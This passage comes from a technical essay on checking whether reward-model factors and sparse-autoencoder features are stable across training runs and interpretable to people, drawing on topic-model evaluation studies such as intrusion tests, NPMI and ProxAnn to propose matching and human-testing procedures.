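The factors could still be stable in practice, and Duan and colleagues tested this by training BNRM in five settings. Besides the main model, they trained two more runs, one model built on a different language model (Gemma-2-2B) and one on a different preference dataset. They sorted factors from all five into seven "semantic families" and concluded that BNRM recovers all seven in every setting. These are the factor numbers they list:

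| Family | Main model | Other dataset | Other language model | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prompt | 236, 55, 421 | 1 | 285 | none | 231, 490, 746, 959 |
| Too shallow or incomplete | 238, 586, 545, 443 | 65, 1020 | 146, 456 | 264, 737, 821, 884 | 128, 396 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 493, 491 | 587, 958, 972 | 146 | 370 | 182 |
| Safety refusal | 343, 433 | 65, 662, 958 | 428, 749 | 205, 823, 917 | 396, 966 |
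| Concise or mathematical | 918 | 856 | none | 536, 821 | none |
| Low-quality or chaotic | 2 | 1 | 285 | none | 93, 839 |
| Unsafe compliance | 691 | 662 | 146, 456 | 823 | 411, 422 |

Only four of the seven families have a factor in all five settings. Concise problem-solving is missing from two settings, although Duan and colleagues give it as an example of a family that always returns.

Several factors also appear in more than one family. Factor 823 in Run 1 and factor 662 in the model trained on other data are each listed under both safety refusal and unsafe compliance, which are opposite ways to respond to a dangerous request. In the model built on Gemma-2-2B, factor 146 belongs to three families, and five factors together cover six families. No factor in the main model belongs to more than one family. This would make sense if the families were defined to fit the main model and factors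 from the other runs were assigned to them afterwards.

GPT-5's description of factor 343 has the same contradiction, since it covers both refusals of harmless requests and explicit harmful or illegal guidance. Of the factor's 149 high-scoring examples, 108 came from the safety part of the test set. Perhaps factors 343, 823 and 662 all track dangerous subject matter, regardless of how the answer deals with it. If so, the label "safety refusal" would mislead an overseer even if the factor returned in every run.

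Sorting factors into broad families is also a weak way to match them. Duan and colleagues name factors 205, 823 and 917 as the counterparts of factor 343 in other seeds, but all three come from the same run. Factor 343 may have split into three, or three different factors may fit the same loose label. To find out, one would have to compare their scores on the same answers and know how often unrelated factors land in the same family, since almost any reward model will have something that fits "low-quality or chaotic".

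Duan and colleagues also offer evidence for interpretability from how the weights affect the scores. In 1,936 test examples (64.9%), they found factors whose scores already favoured the better answer and whose weights widened the gap. In 761 (25.5%), some scores favoured the worse answer and weights near zero suppressed them, which they call error rectification. But the amount of error to rectify depends on how the model divides each product between score and weight. If one multiplies every factor score by its weight and then sets all the non-zero weights to 1, every reward stays the same, but the scores alone now rank every pair as the reward does, so the weights have no errors to correct.

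In the paper's one human evaluation, two experts with PhDs compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers. The evaluation measured the quality of a chatbot trained with BNRM and did not involve the factors.

### What Reward Basis Decomposition can identify

Eldagla and colleagues proved that their own method has the same ambiguity, and chose what to interpret accordingly. In Reward Basis Decomposition, user $u$ gives an answer the reward

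$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

where $e$ is the internal summary of the prompt and answer, the columns of $V$ are reward directions that all users share, $\bar{w}$ holds the weights common to everyone, and $\delta_u$ holds user $u$'s departures from them. Replace $V$ with $VR$ and multiply the weights by $R^{-1}$, for any invertible $R$, and both the predictions and the training penalty stay the same. The data can therefore identify the space that the columns span, but not the columns themselves. With a suitable $R$, a column can be made to point towards honesty, away from it or anywhere else in that space.

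Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only products that no remix can alter. The main one is the population direction $V\bar{w}$, which represents what users have in common. They compare it across runs by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

After 1,500 training steps, ten seeds gave directions with an average cosine of 0.82. After 10,000 steps the average was 0.9999, although accuracy on new pairs rose only from 0.680 to 0.681. Someone who stopped training when accuracy levelled off would have wrongly concluded that the direction depended on the seed.

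Changing the data had a larger effect. The cosine was 0.86 across five ways of dividing the data into training and test sets. It fell to 0.37 when Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to two separate halves of the 941 users, but the two directions still gave new pairs very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.92. Vectors can differ in ways that rarely affect the scores of real answers, so testers should compare the factors' scores as well as their directions.

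The user-specific parts, by contrast, contained no reproducible information about individual users, and removing them changed accuracy on new pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To check whether the method could find such information, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with known tastes. For these users, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than another user's direction did. In two real datasets, the difference was roughly zero. When they added an artificial preference to one of the real datasets, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. The method can therefore recover strong individual tastes, but it might miss weaker ones. Even with artificial users, it matched only about half of them to their own direction.

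The description of a factor can change even when the factor itself is stable. To describe the population direction, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of texts that differ in one quality, such as fluency. They averaged the differences between the two texts' internal summaries to get a concept direction. They repeated this for six concepts, using two language models with identical prompts. The two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67. The cosine was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, so the two repetition directions pointed partly away from each other. Random variation in the texts was not the cause, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99.

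The population direction's cosines with these concepts were all below 0.08 in absolute value. When Eldagla and colleagues switched to the second set of texts, the concepts kept their order, but diversity no longer stood out from random directions. They advise researchers to report which model wrote the texts or to average over several models.

### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

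An autoencoder's features have to rebuild the model's whole internal state rather than only a reward, so fewer sets of features will fit. But *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that when there are more features than numbers in the state, many sets of features, called dictionaries, can still rebuild the same data equally well. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should make feature consistency a priority, describes conditions under which a dictionary is provably unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. These conditions depend on both the dictionary and how the data combine its features, and researchers can't assume that a language model meets them.

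Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features depend on the random seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each feature has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that rebuilds the state from it. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the runs shared 42% of about 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any other run.

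Features without a partner often had good descriptions. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The closest feature that the matching could assign to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and concerned characters inside longer words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a feature with a good description may still not reappear after retraining.

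Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or the number active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders than for an older type that uses a penalty to keep activations small. SARM uses TopK with 65,536 features, so its features may be hard to reproduce. WIMHF's 32 features should be easier to reproduce.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature returns. They compared only decoder vectors, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. With ten times the training data, the share of these unstable features still levelled off at about 8%.

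The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them damaged the rebuilt state less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features spanned much the same space in every run, but each run divided that space differently, as $R$ does in Reward Basis Decomposition. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which they confined to a two-dimensional plane. Those 20 reappeared in about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

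They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing for the autoencoders to find. Automatic tests could still give the feature descriptions high scores, but hardly any features reappeared after retraining. This is the best argument for checking stability before descriptions, because the stability check revealed a failure that the description scores did not.

Movva and colleagues ran a smaller check on WIMHF. They trained it on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, using two seeds for one comparison and two embedding models for the other. They paired each feature with the one from the other run that had the most similar description, and concluded that features generally have close counterparts. Their five example pairs for each comparison are mostly convincing. In one, "explicitly references physical harm, punishment, or death" was paired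 with a feature about harming others or causing suffering. In a looser pair, a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action was matched with one about brief answers that lack detail.

These examples don't establish how many features reappeared in the second run. Every feature has a nearest neighbour, even if it has no true counterpart, and Movva and colleagues give neither a match rate nor a chance baseline. Many of the features they list concern refusing, deflecting or asking questions, so two features could look similar without being true counterparts. Comparing descriptions also makes it hard to separate the features from GPT-5's wording of them. Both runs score the same pairs of answers, so comparing those scores would test the features separately from the wording.

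### How to match factors across runs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) usefully defines success as independent training runs yielding approximately the same dictionary and feature activations, apart from order and sign. A test for reward factors could go as follows.

1. **Retrain the model several times.** Change only the seed at first, then the sample of preference data, then the language model. Continue each run until the factors stop changing, even if accuracy levelled off earlier. Five runs per condition would give a rough estimate of how often each factor returns.
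2. **Score the same new answers in every run.** Use pairs of answers to the same prompt and record the difference in each factor's score, since only differences affect the predicted choice. Otherwise two factors could correlate merely because both respond to prompts about cooking. In expert mixtures the routing weight is the same for both answers, so compare the routing weights across prompts and the experts' score gaps across pairs.
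3. **Correlate every factor in one run with every factor in the other.** Leave out factors that never activate or have zero weight. If both runs decompose the same frozen model, compare the factors' vectors as well. If the language model itself was retrained, its internal numbers may have changed meaning, and only the scores are comparable.
4. **Pair the factors one to one.** The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. Set a threshold for a match beforehand, and report how the result changes with other thresholds.
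5. **Repeat the pairing on data with no real matches.** This gives the chance baseline.

An invented example shows why the pairing should be one to one:

| | Run B, factor 1 | Run B, factor 2 | Run B, factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, factor 1 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Run A, factor 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Run A, factor 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

If each factor in Run A is matched to its nearest neighbour, factors 2 and 3 are both matched to factor 3 in Run B. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, for a total similarity of 2.04. At a threshold of 0.7, only factor 1 counts as recovered. The choice of matching method often matters little in large autoencoders, where Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches with both methods. It is more likely to matter for a few broad, overlapping factors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight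 Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of features above 0.7 and the stricter share on which encoder and decoder agree, so readers can see how much the result depends on how a match is defined.

The best of many correlations can be high by luck, so the matches need a chance baseline. The simplest is to shuffle the answer pairs in one run, so that its scores no longer line up with the other run's, and then match the factors again. If the scores were roughly normal, the best correlation between a given factor and 1,024 unrelated ones would average about 0.23 with 200 answer pairs and about 0.07 with 2,000. Sparse scores can produce larger flukes, so shuffling the real scores is safer than using a formula. For vectors, *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of autoencoders on networks that solve physics equations, matches two random dictionaries of the same size as a baseline.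 It also correlates the activations of the best-matched features, since vectors and activations can behave differently.

Shuffling is an easy baseline to beat, because any two factors that respond to length will correlate. A harder baseline, based on the remix at the start of this section, is to mix one run's factors at random, keeping every reward the same and all scores non-negative, and match the result with the original. If a real second run matches no better than these random mixtures, the two runs do not share factors, though their factors may span the same space.

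The descriptions of the factors need to be checked too. The same language model can describe the factors of each run separately. People then see a description from one run and pick which of five descriptions from the other run belongs to the matched factor. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some of the wrong options should be about similar subjects, so that people cannot succeed just by noticing that two descriptions both mention refusals.

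The share of factors that return can be misleading on its own. Suppose 120 of 300 active factors return, but they account for 85% of the reward differences between answers. An overseer could learn those 120 and understand most of what the reward model does on ordinary answers. For the rest, testers could look for groups of factors that span the same space in each run and describe each group as a whole. Developers could also build the decomposition from factors that return. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for autoencoders by pooling features from several runs and keeping the most stable. After brief further training, the result rebuilt the model's states almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

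Testers should check rare factors separately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A factor for an unusual kind of dangerous request could therefore fail to return after retraining, and its absence would barely affect an average taken over ordinary answers. The new answers should include enough replies to such requests to test directly whether the factor returns.

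## What topic models showed about automatic scores and human judgement

A factor that appears in every training run can still mean nothing to people. *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010) reports examples of this in topic models. One topic learned from news articles began with "dog, moment, hand, face, love, self". All nine raters called it useless, although topics like this were stable features of the data and not accidents of training.

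Researchers have tested topics on people since 2009, and for almost as long they have looked for automatic scores that could replace those tests. Developers of reward factors have the same incentive, because computing a score is much cheaper than running an experiment with people.

### Intruder words and intruder topics

Before 2009, researchers usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood. They set some documents aside, trained the model on the rest, and computed the probability it assigned to the words in the held-out documents. This measure depends only on the model's predictions, so a model could score well with topics that nobody could understand. As evidence that the topics were meaningful, most papers only printed a few of them.

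In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) reported the first experiments on whether people could interpret topics. They designed two tasks, now called intrusion tests, in which people pick out the item that does not belong.

In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order and has to find the intruder. Five are a topic's most probable words. The intruder has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. If the five words belong together, the intruder should be obvious, as "apple" is among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow". If they don't, people have to guess, and will be right about one time in six.

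A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder. One topic from the *New York Times* consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic, so the topic scored badly.

Topic intrusion tests whether the model assigns sensible topics to documents. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics that the model finds most strongly in the document. The fourth is a random choice from the topics that it finds only weakly, and the person has to pick it out. Chang and colleagues scored the answers of $S$ people about document $d$ by

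$$\text{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log \theta_{d,*} - \log \theta_{d,s}\big)$$

where $\theta_{d,*}$ is the strength of the true intruder in the document and $\theta_{d,s}$ is the strength of the topic that person $s$ picked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three main topics have strengths of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and the intruder 0.01. Anyone who picks the intruder scores 0. Picking the topic with strength 0.15 scores $\log(0.01/0.15) = -2.7$, and picking the one with strength 0.50 scores −3.9. The penalty is therefore largest when people reject the topic that the model finds most strongly. Among Wikipedia articles, "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored well. "Book" scored badly because the article covers history, science and commerce, and people disagreed with the model about which topics belonged.

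Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, which differ mainly in how topics can combine. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mix of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that topics occur almost independently. The correlated topic model lets some topics occur together more often than others, as topics about courts and crime might in a newspaper. The researchers trained each kind with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles, and again on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did each task.

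The correlated topic model had the best held-out likelihood in most cases. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.387, against −7.427 for LDA, so it gave unseen words about 4% higher probability on average. But its topics did worst when people judged them. LDA usually had the best results in word intrusion, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat the correlated topic model in topic intrusion. When Chang and colleagues plotted the human results against likelihood, the results tended to get worse as likelihood rose in both tasks.

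The design may have put the correlated topic model at a disadvantage. As Chang and colleagues point out, its topics are related, so an intruder word might have come from a neighbouring topic and been harder to spot. Models with more topics also tend to have higher likelihood and narrower topics, which may account for part of the downward slope. The experiment therefore establishes that researchers can't use fit as a substitute for asking people, but not that better fit makes topics harder to read.

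### Scoring topics by how often their words occur together

A year later, Newman and colleagues looked for an automatic score that would agree with human ratings. They trained LDA on 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books, picked 237 topics at random and asked nine people to rate each one from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). The raters had to consider whether they could imagine using the topic to search for documents on a subject, and how easily they could think of a short label for the topic.

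They then tried to predict the ratings with scores based on WordNet (a database of word meanings), Wikipedia and Google searches. The most consistent score was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. They counted words in ten-word windows of text from more than two million Wikipedia articles and took the median PMI over all pairs of a topic's top ten words. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.78 for news and 0.74 for books. The correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.79 for news and 0.82 for books, so PMI predicted the ratings nearly as well as another person did. A score that counted matches in the titles of Google results did better on news, at 0.80, but fell to 0.51 on books.

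Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, improved on PMI with a normalised version, NPMI, which became the standard coherence score:

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

Here $P(w_i)$ is the share of windows that contain word $w_i$, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. Suppose "striker" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 windows, "league" in 1 of every 100, and both together in 1 of every 5,000. By chance, they would occur together in only 1 of every 100,000, so the observed rate is 20 times the chance rate. NPMI is $\log 20 / {-\log 0.0002} = 3.00/8.52 = 0.35$. Two words that always occur together have an NPMI of 1, unrelated words have 0, and words that never occur together approach −1. A topic's score is the sum or average over all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for ten words.

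The denominator corrects a bias towards rare words. If two words always occur together, their PMI is 9.2 when they appear in 1 of every 10,000 windows but only 4.6 when they appear in 1 of every 100. Lau and colleagues present two Wikipedia topics that people gave the top rating: "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and "city, county, district, population, town". On a scale from 0 to 1, their PMI scores were 0.61 and 0.34, and their NPMI scores were 0.59 and 0.52.

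To validate the scores, they returned to the topics of Chang and colleagues, for which they already had intrusion results, and collected ratings from about eight people per topic. They then computed correlations at two levels, first using the average scores of whole topic models and then the scores of single topics.

| Correlation between | Wikipedia | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and ratings, averaged over each model | 0.90 | 0.98 |
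| NPMI and ratings, single topics | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| One rater and the other raters, single topics | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| NPMI and word intrusion, single topics | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Two halves of the intrusion participants, single topics | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The high correlations for whole models each rest on only nine models (three kinds in three sizes). With nine independent points, a correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.60 to 0.98. Averaging over 50 or more topics also hides errors that cancel out. For single topics, NPMI still agreed with the average rating at least as well as one rater did, but it predicted people's intrusion results less well than other people's results did.

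### Neural topic models

After 2014, most developers of topic models relied on NPMI. They also switched to neural topic models, which learn topics with neural networks and often use word embeddings. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to check whether NPMI still matched human judgements of topics from these newer models.

The study began with a review of 40 papers that presented neural topic models and reported better coherence than earlier models. None had systematically evaluated the topics with people. Twenty-six used NPMI, a score based on how often words occur together. Only ten papers named the texts they had used to count these co-occurrences, although the choice of texts affects how well the score agrees with human judgement. Eleven reported repeated runs or tested whether differences were statistically significant.

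Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. For a fair comparison, they tried 164 settings for each model and kept the setting that gave the highest NPMI. They calculated that each topic needed at least 15 raters for a 90% chance of detecting the differences they sought, so the eight that Chang and colleagues used were too few.

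D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI scores, and LDA came second. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI over each topic's top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. The human results were much closer. People did better at word intrusion with D-VAE's topics, but they gave LDA's topics higher ratings.

For single topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human results ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts. One person's answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the average of the others, so noisy ratings can't be the main reason these correlations were low. A related score called $C_V$, which uses a wider window of 110 words, did about as well as NPMI.

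A correlation of 0.4 might still be good enough to pick the better of two models, so Hoyle and colleagues tested this. They drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150, treated each as the output of a separate model, and tested whether the sets differed in automatic score and in human results. They repeated this 1,000 times. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI came with no meaningful difference in the human results. The lowest share for any automatic score was 19%, for $C_V$.

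Unfamiliar words explain part of the gap. One of D-VAE's topics, "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", had an NPMI of 0.456, against 0.285 for LDA's "album, band, music, song, released". Words about fungi rarely occur except near one another, which raises their NPMI, but few crowdworkers know a word like "basidia". Participants said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results in the human evaluation improved substantially. Even then, the automatic scores overstated the differences between models.

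Choosing the models by NPMI may also matter. The setting that scores highest out of 164 may have better topics, or it may just have topics that suit NPMI. The second possibility may be especially likely for neural models, because word embeddings already contain much of the co-occurrence information that NPMI measures.

### Asking experts to name topics

Most people who use topic models want to know what a collection of documents is about, so they have to name each topic. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, argued that tests should include this step. Earlier studies had asked raters whether they could label a topic, but people are poor judges of their own performance, so Doogan and Buntine had their raters write the label.

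The study used about 124,000 tweets on Australian politics. Four experts, chosen for their different political views, each saw the top ten words of 780 topics from two kinds of topic model. They wrote a label for each topic, or "NA" if they couldn't. Doogan and Buntine recorded how many experts could label each topic and how often their labels agreed. No coherence score, including NPMI, correlated significantly with either measure. The topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron" came ninth out of 60 by NPMI, but the experts could not label it. Colour words often occur together in ordinary text, whatever the tweets were about.

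Two experts also read the 30 most representative tweets for each of 120 topics, agreed on a label, and compared it with the label based on the topic's words. For one topic, they had labelled the words "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation" as gun control, but the tweets were about a law against foreign interference. Someone who tested only the word list would have passed this topic, because the words suggest a clear but wrong subject.

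NPMI did somewhat better when Doogan and Buntine counted words in Australian news articles instead of Wikipedia. For the top quarter of LDA's topics, this version correlated at 0.83 with how well the two labels matched. This could mean that a score needs reference texts from the right field. But that quarter was only 15 of 60 topics, and they tested many combinations of scores and subsets, so the result could also be luck.

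The lack of correlation elsewhere is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of experts who could label a topic only ranges from zero to four, and such a coarse measure can miss a moderate relationship. The study also covers only one collection of slangy tweets. But the examples of misleading labels don't depend on these statistics, and they show why a test should include the documents as well as the words.

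### The case for automatic scores

Having 15 people rate each topic for all 164 settings that Hoyle and colleagues tried would be impractical, so developers need an easier method for routine decisions. NPMI can at least filter out some of the worst topics. The correlations in both large validation studies were positive, and for the older models NPMI agreed with average ratings about as well as a single rater did. Automatic scores are better used to choose which models to test with people than as evidence that people understand the highest-scoring model.

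Some automatic scores also match human judgement better than others. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Their participants were philosophy students who knew the vocabulary. Besides using word intrusion, they designed a task called topic word mixing, in which people see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. This task measures whether people can tell topics apart. Its automatic counterpart is diversity, the share of different words among the top words of all topics. If ten topics with ten top words each contain 90 different words in total, diversity is 0.9.

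Of the six methods, Top2Vec had the highest coherence, with $C_V$ between 0.72 and 0.80, but the lowest accuracy in word intrusion, at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90%. Diversity agreed better with human judgement. Top2Vec had almost perfect diversity and also the best results in topic word mixing. When the methods are ranked by their average results, the rank correlation is −0.6 between coherence and word intrusion, and about 0.5 between diversity and word mixing. Neither correlation is reliable with only six methods, and the confidence intervals for individual models were wide. Diversity is also easier to measure than coherence, since it only requires counting repeated words.

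Language models offer a different kind of automatic score because they can do the same tasks as people. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, found that language models' judgements correlated more strongly with people's than older scores did. The models agreed with people better on rating word lists than on word intrusion. Rahimi et al. (2023), in *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, also found that coherence scores based on a language model outperformed older ones. Yang, Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, use a language model to evaluate topics and document representations together.

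The most thorough test of language models as judges comes from Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, who designed a task close to what researchers actually do with topics. It has three steps:

1. **Label.** A person sees 15 top words and seven documents that score high on a topic, and writes a name for the category.
2. **Fit.** The person sees seven more documents, with topic scores that range from high to low, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the category. One further document has almost none of the topic, as a control.
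3. **Rank.** The person orders the documents by how well they represent the category.

If the person has understood the topic, and the topic is good, these judgements should follow the model's own scores. At least four crowdworkers judged each of 48 topics, which came from three topic models trained on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills in the US Congress. To check that the task was clear, Hoyle and colleagues also used groups of articles that Wikipedia's editors had sorted by subject. Agreement between people on these groups was 0.80 for fit and 0.86 for ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement on topics from the bills was between 0.31 and 0.49. The low agreement therefore probably came from the topics, not the instructions. LDA did best in the human judgements, ahead of two more modern methods.

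Language models then did the same task. For single documents, the probability that a small version of GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen person was between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the step and the corpus. For the smallest Llama model, it was only 0.22 to 0.53. So a language model could replace one crowdworker, but only if it was good enough.

Ranking whole topics by quality was harder. NPMI had practically no correlation with the human ranking (−0.18 to 0.01), while the correlations for GPT-4o were between 0.22 and 0.31. Even the ranking from one person's answers had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.41 with the ranking from everyone else's, so a language model can hardly be expected to do much better.

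Hoyle and colleagues note that people often disagree about what a bad topic means, and that this disagreement is one of the best signs that the topic is bad. A single judge gives only one interpretation, however accurate, so using a stronger language model as the judge would not remove this limitation. Finding out whether overseers will understand a topic in the same way still requires asking several of them.

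### Errors in the tests with people

Human results are no perfect standard either. Hoyle and colleagues' 2021 experiment includes several topics on which NPMI, ratings and word intrusion gave very different results:

| Topic (first words) | NPMI | Average rating, 1 to 3 | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, board of directors | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
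| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, New York | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The topic containing "condolences" and "board of directors" comes from death notices, and the one containing "bedroom" and "taxes" comes from property listings. Both make sense to anyone who knows that the *New York Times* prints these. But only 23% of participants found the intruder in either topic, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. They saw five of the topic's top ten words without any articles, so an unrelated word may have seemed no stranger than "taxes" among the names of rooms. In these cases, the high NPMI was arguably more accurate than the intrusion results. Most people who rated the death-notice topic also recognised that its words belonged together.

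Lau and colleagues had already found that ratings and word intrusion often disagree about individual topics, with correlations of only 0.64 to 0.67. One odd word in a good topic is enough to spoil an intrusion question. People rated a topic about business highly, but they picked its odd word, "loch", instead of the true intruder. An intruder can also happen to fit the topic, as "village" did in a list about census data. Conversely, a bad topic can score well if the intruder stands out. Everyone picked "unionist" from "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", so a meaningless list of common words got a perfect score.

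Prouteau and colleagues measured one cause of such errors, the similarity in meaning between each intruder and the topic's words. People did slightly worse when the similarity was higher, with a correlation of −0.145. Some topic models had received easier intruders than others. Correcting for this did not change the ranking of the six methods, but a tester can choose intruders of similar difficulty from the start.

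Using more than one kind of human test fixes most of these errors. If a topic gets high ratings but low intrusion accuracy, the tester can look at which words people picked as intruders to find out whether the problem was in the topic or the question.

### What carries over to reward factors

Accuracy on new preference pairs is the reward-model counterpart of held-out likelihood. Both measure how well a model predicts, not whether people can understand its parts. The downward trend that Chang and colleagues found need not hold for reward models, but matching an ordinary reward model's accuracy is not evidence that a decomposition is interpretable.

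The history of NPMI also suggests that testers should validate an automatic score on the same kind of model they want to use it for. A score that works for the features of a language model may fail on BNRM's factors, as NPMI did on neural topic models. Testers should check the score on individual factors, because an overseer may need to read factor 343, which can be unreadable even if the average factor is readable. If developers use the score to choose between many training runs, testers should check it again on the run they chose.

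The topic model studies suggest that around 15 people per factor is a reasonable starting point. Participants should say whether they are familiar with the material, since a factor for correct use of statistical tests may seem meaningless to people who have never used one. Testers should also include some items with a known answer, as Hoyle and colleagues (2025) did with Wikipedia's own categories, to find out whether poor results come from the factors or from the task.

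NPMI has no direct equivalent for reward model factors. It relies on counting how often the same words occur together across thousands of texts, but most chatbot answers occur only once. A developer could instead measure how similar the high-scoring answers are by comparing their embeddings, but that score would mostly reflect subject matter. Ten apologies on ten different subjects might score as dissimilar, even though any reader would notice that they are all apologies.

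Answers also take much longer to read than words. A word intrusion question has only six words, while six answers of 150 words each take about four minutes to read, so each participant can judge far fewer factors. Longer texts also have more in common by accident. Five words can share little except meaning, but five answers may share a subject, length, tone and layout, and only one of these may matter to the factor. Intrusion tests that use answers therefore need carefully chosen intruders.

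The three steps of *ProxAnn* are a better template for testing reward factors than word intrusion alone, because overseers have to infer a factor's meaning from example answers. People name what they see in the examples, then apply that name to new texts with a range of scores. This procedure would have exposed the confusion between gun control and foreign interference.

None of these tests covers weights, because a topic only describes what a document is about. A reward factor also has a weight, which determines how the factor affects the score. Every participant might recognise refusals in the examples for factor 343 and sort new answers perfectly, but still wrongly think the factor lowers the score. They might also learn to recognise a factor that has no effect on the score because its weight is zero.

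## Testing whether people see what a factor's examples have in common

Testers should start with the weakest of the five claims, that a factor's high-scoring answers look alike to people who have not seen its description. They can adapt Chang and colleagues' word intrusion task, as long as people cannot pick out the intruder by its length or subject.

### Building an intrusion question

A rater sees six answers in random order, each below the prompt it replies to. Five score high on the factor, and the sixth, the intruder, scores low on it but high on another factor. The rater picks the answer that does not belong, without seeing any description, factor score or factor weight. A rater who guesses is right one time in six.

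In an invented example, a factor responds to refusals. Five answers decline to give medical advice, and the intruder explains how to treat a sprained ankle. If the refusals have about 40 words each and the explanation has 300, raters can find the intruder by its length alone. If the refusals all concern drug doses, raters can find it by its subject. To prevent this, testers could build each question as follows.

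1. **Score a large set of new answers on every factor.** Keep those of similar length, for example between 80 and 160 words.
2. **Draw five answers that score high on the factor.** They should reply to different prompts on one subject. If there are too few of these, take all six answers from different subjects, so that no subject stands out.
3. **Choose the intruder from the same length range.** Its score should be near the bottom for this factor and near the top for another. If the five share a subject, the intruder should share it too.
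4. **Compare the layout.** An intruder should not be the only answer with headings, a list or computer code.

The intruder has to score high on another factor because an answer that scores low on every factor may be empty or garbled, which raters would notice. That other factor also has to be different enough from the one under test. In the mixture model of Wang and colleagues, a language model described two experts as handling harmful requests, and their routing weights had a correlation of 0.96, so a prompt from one would be useless as an intruder for the other.

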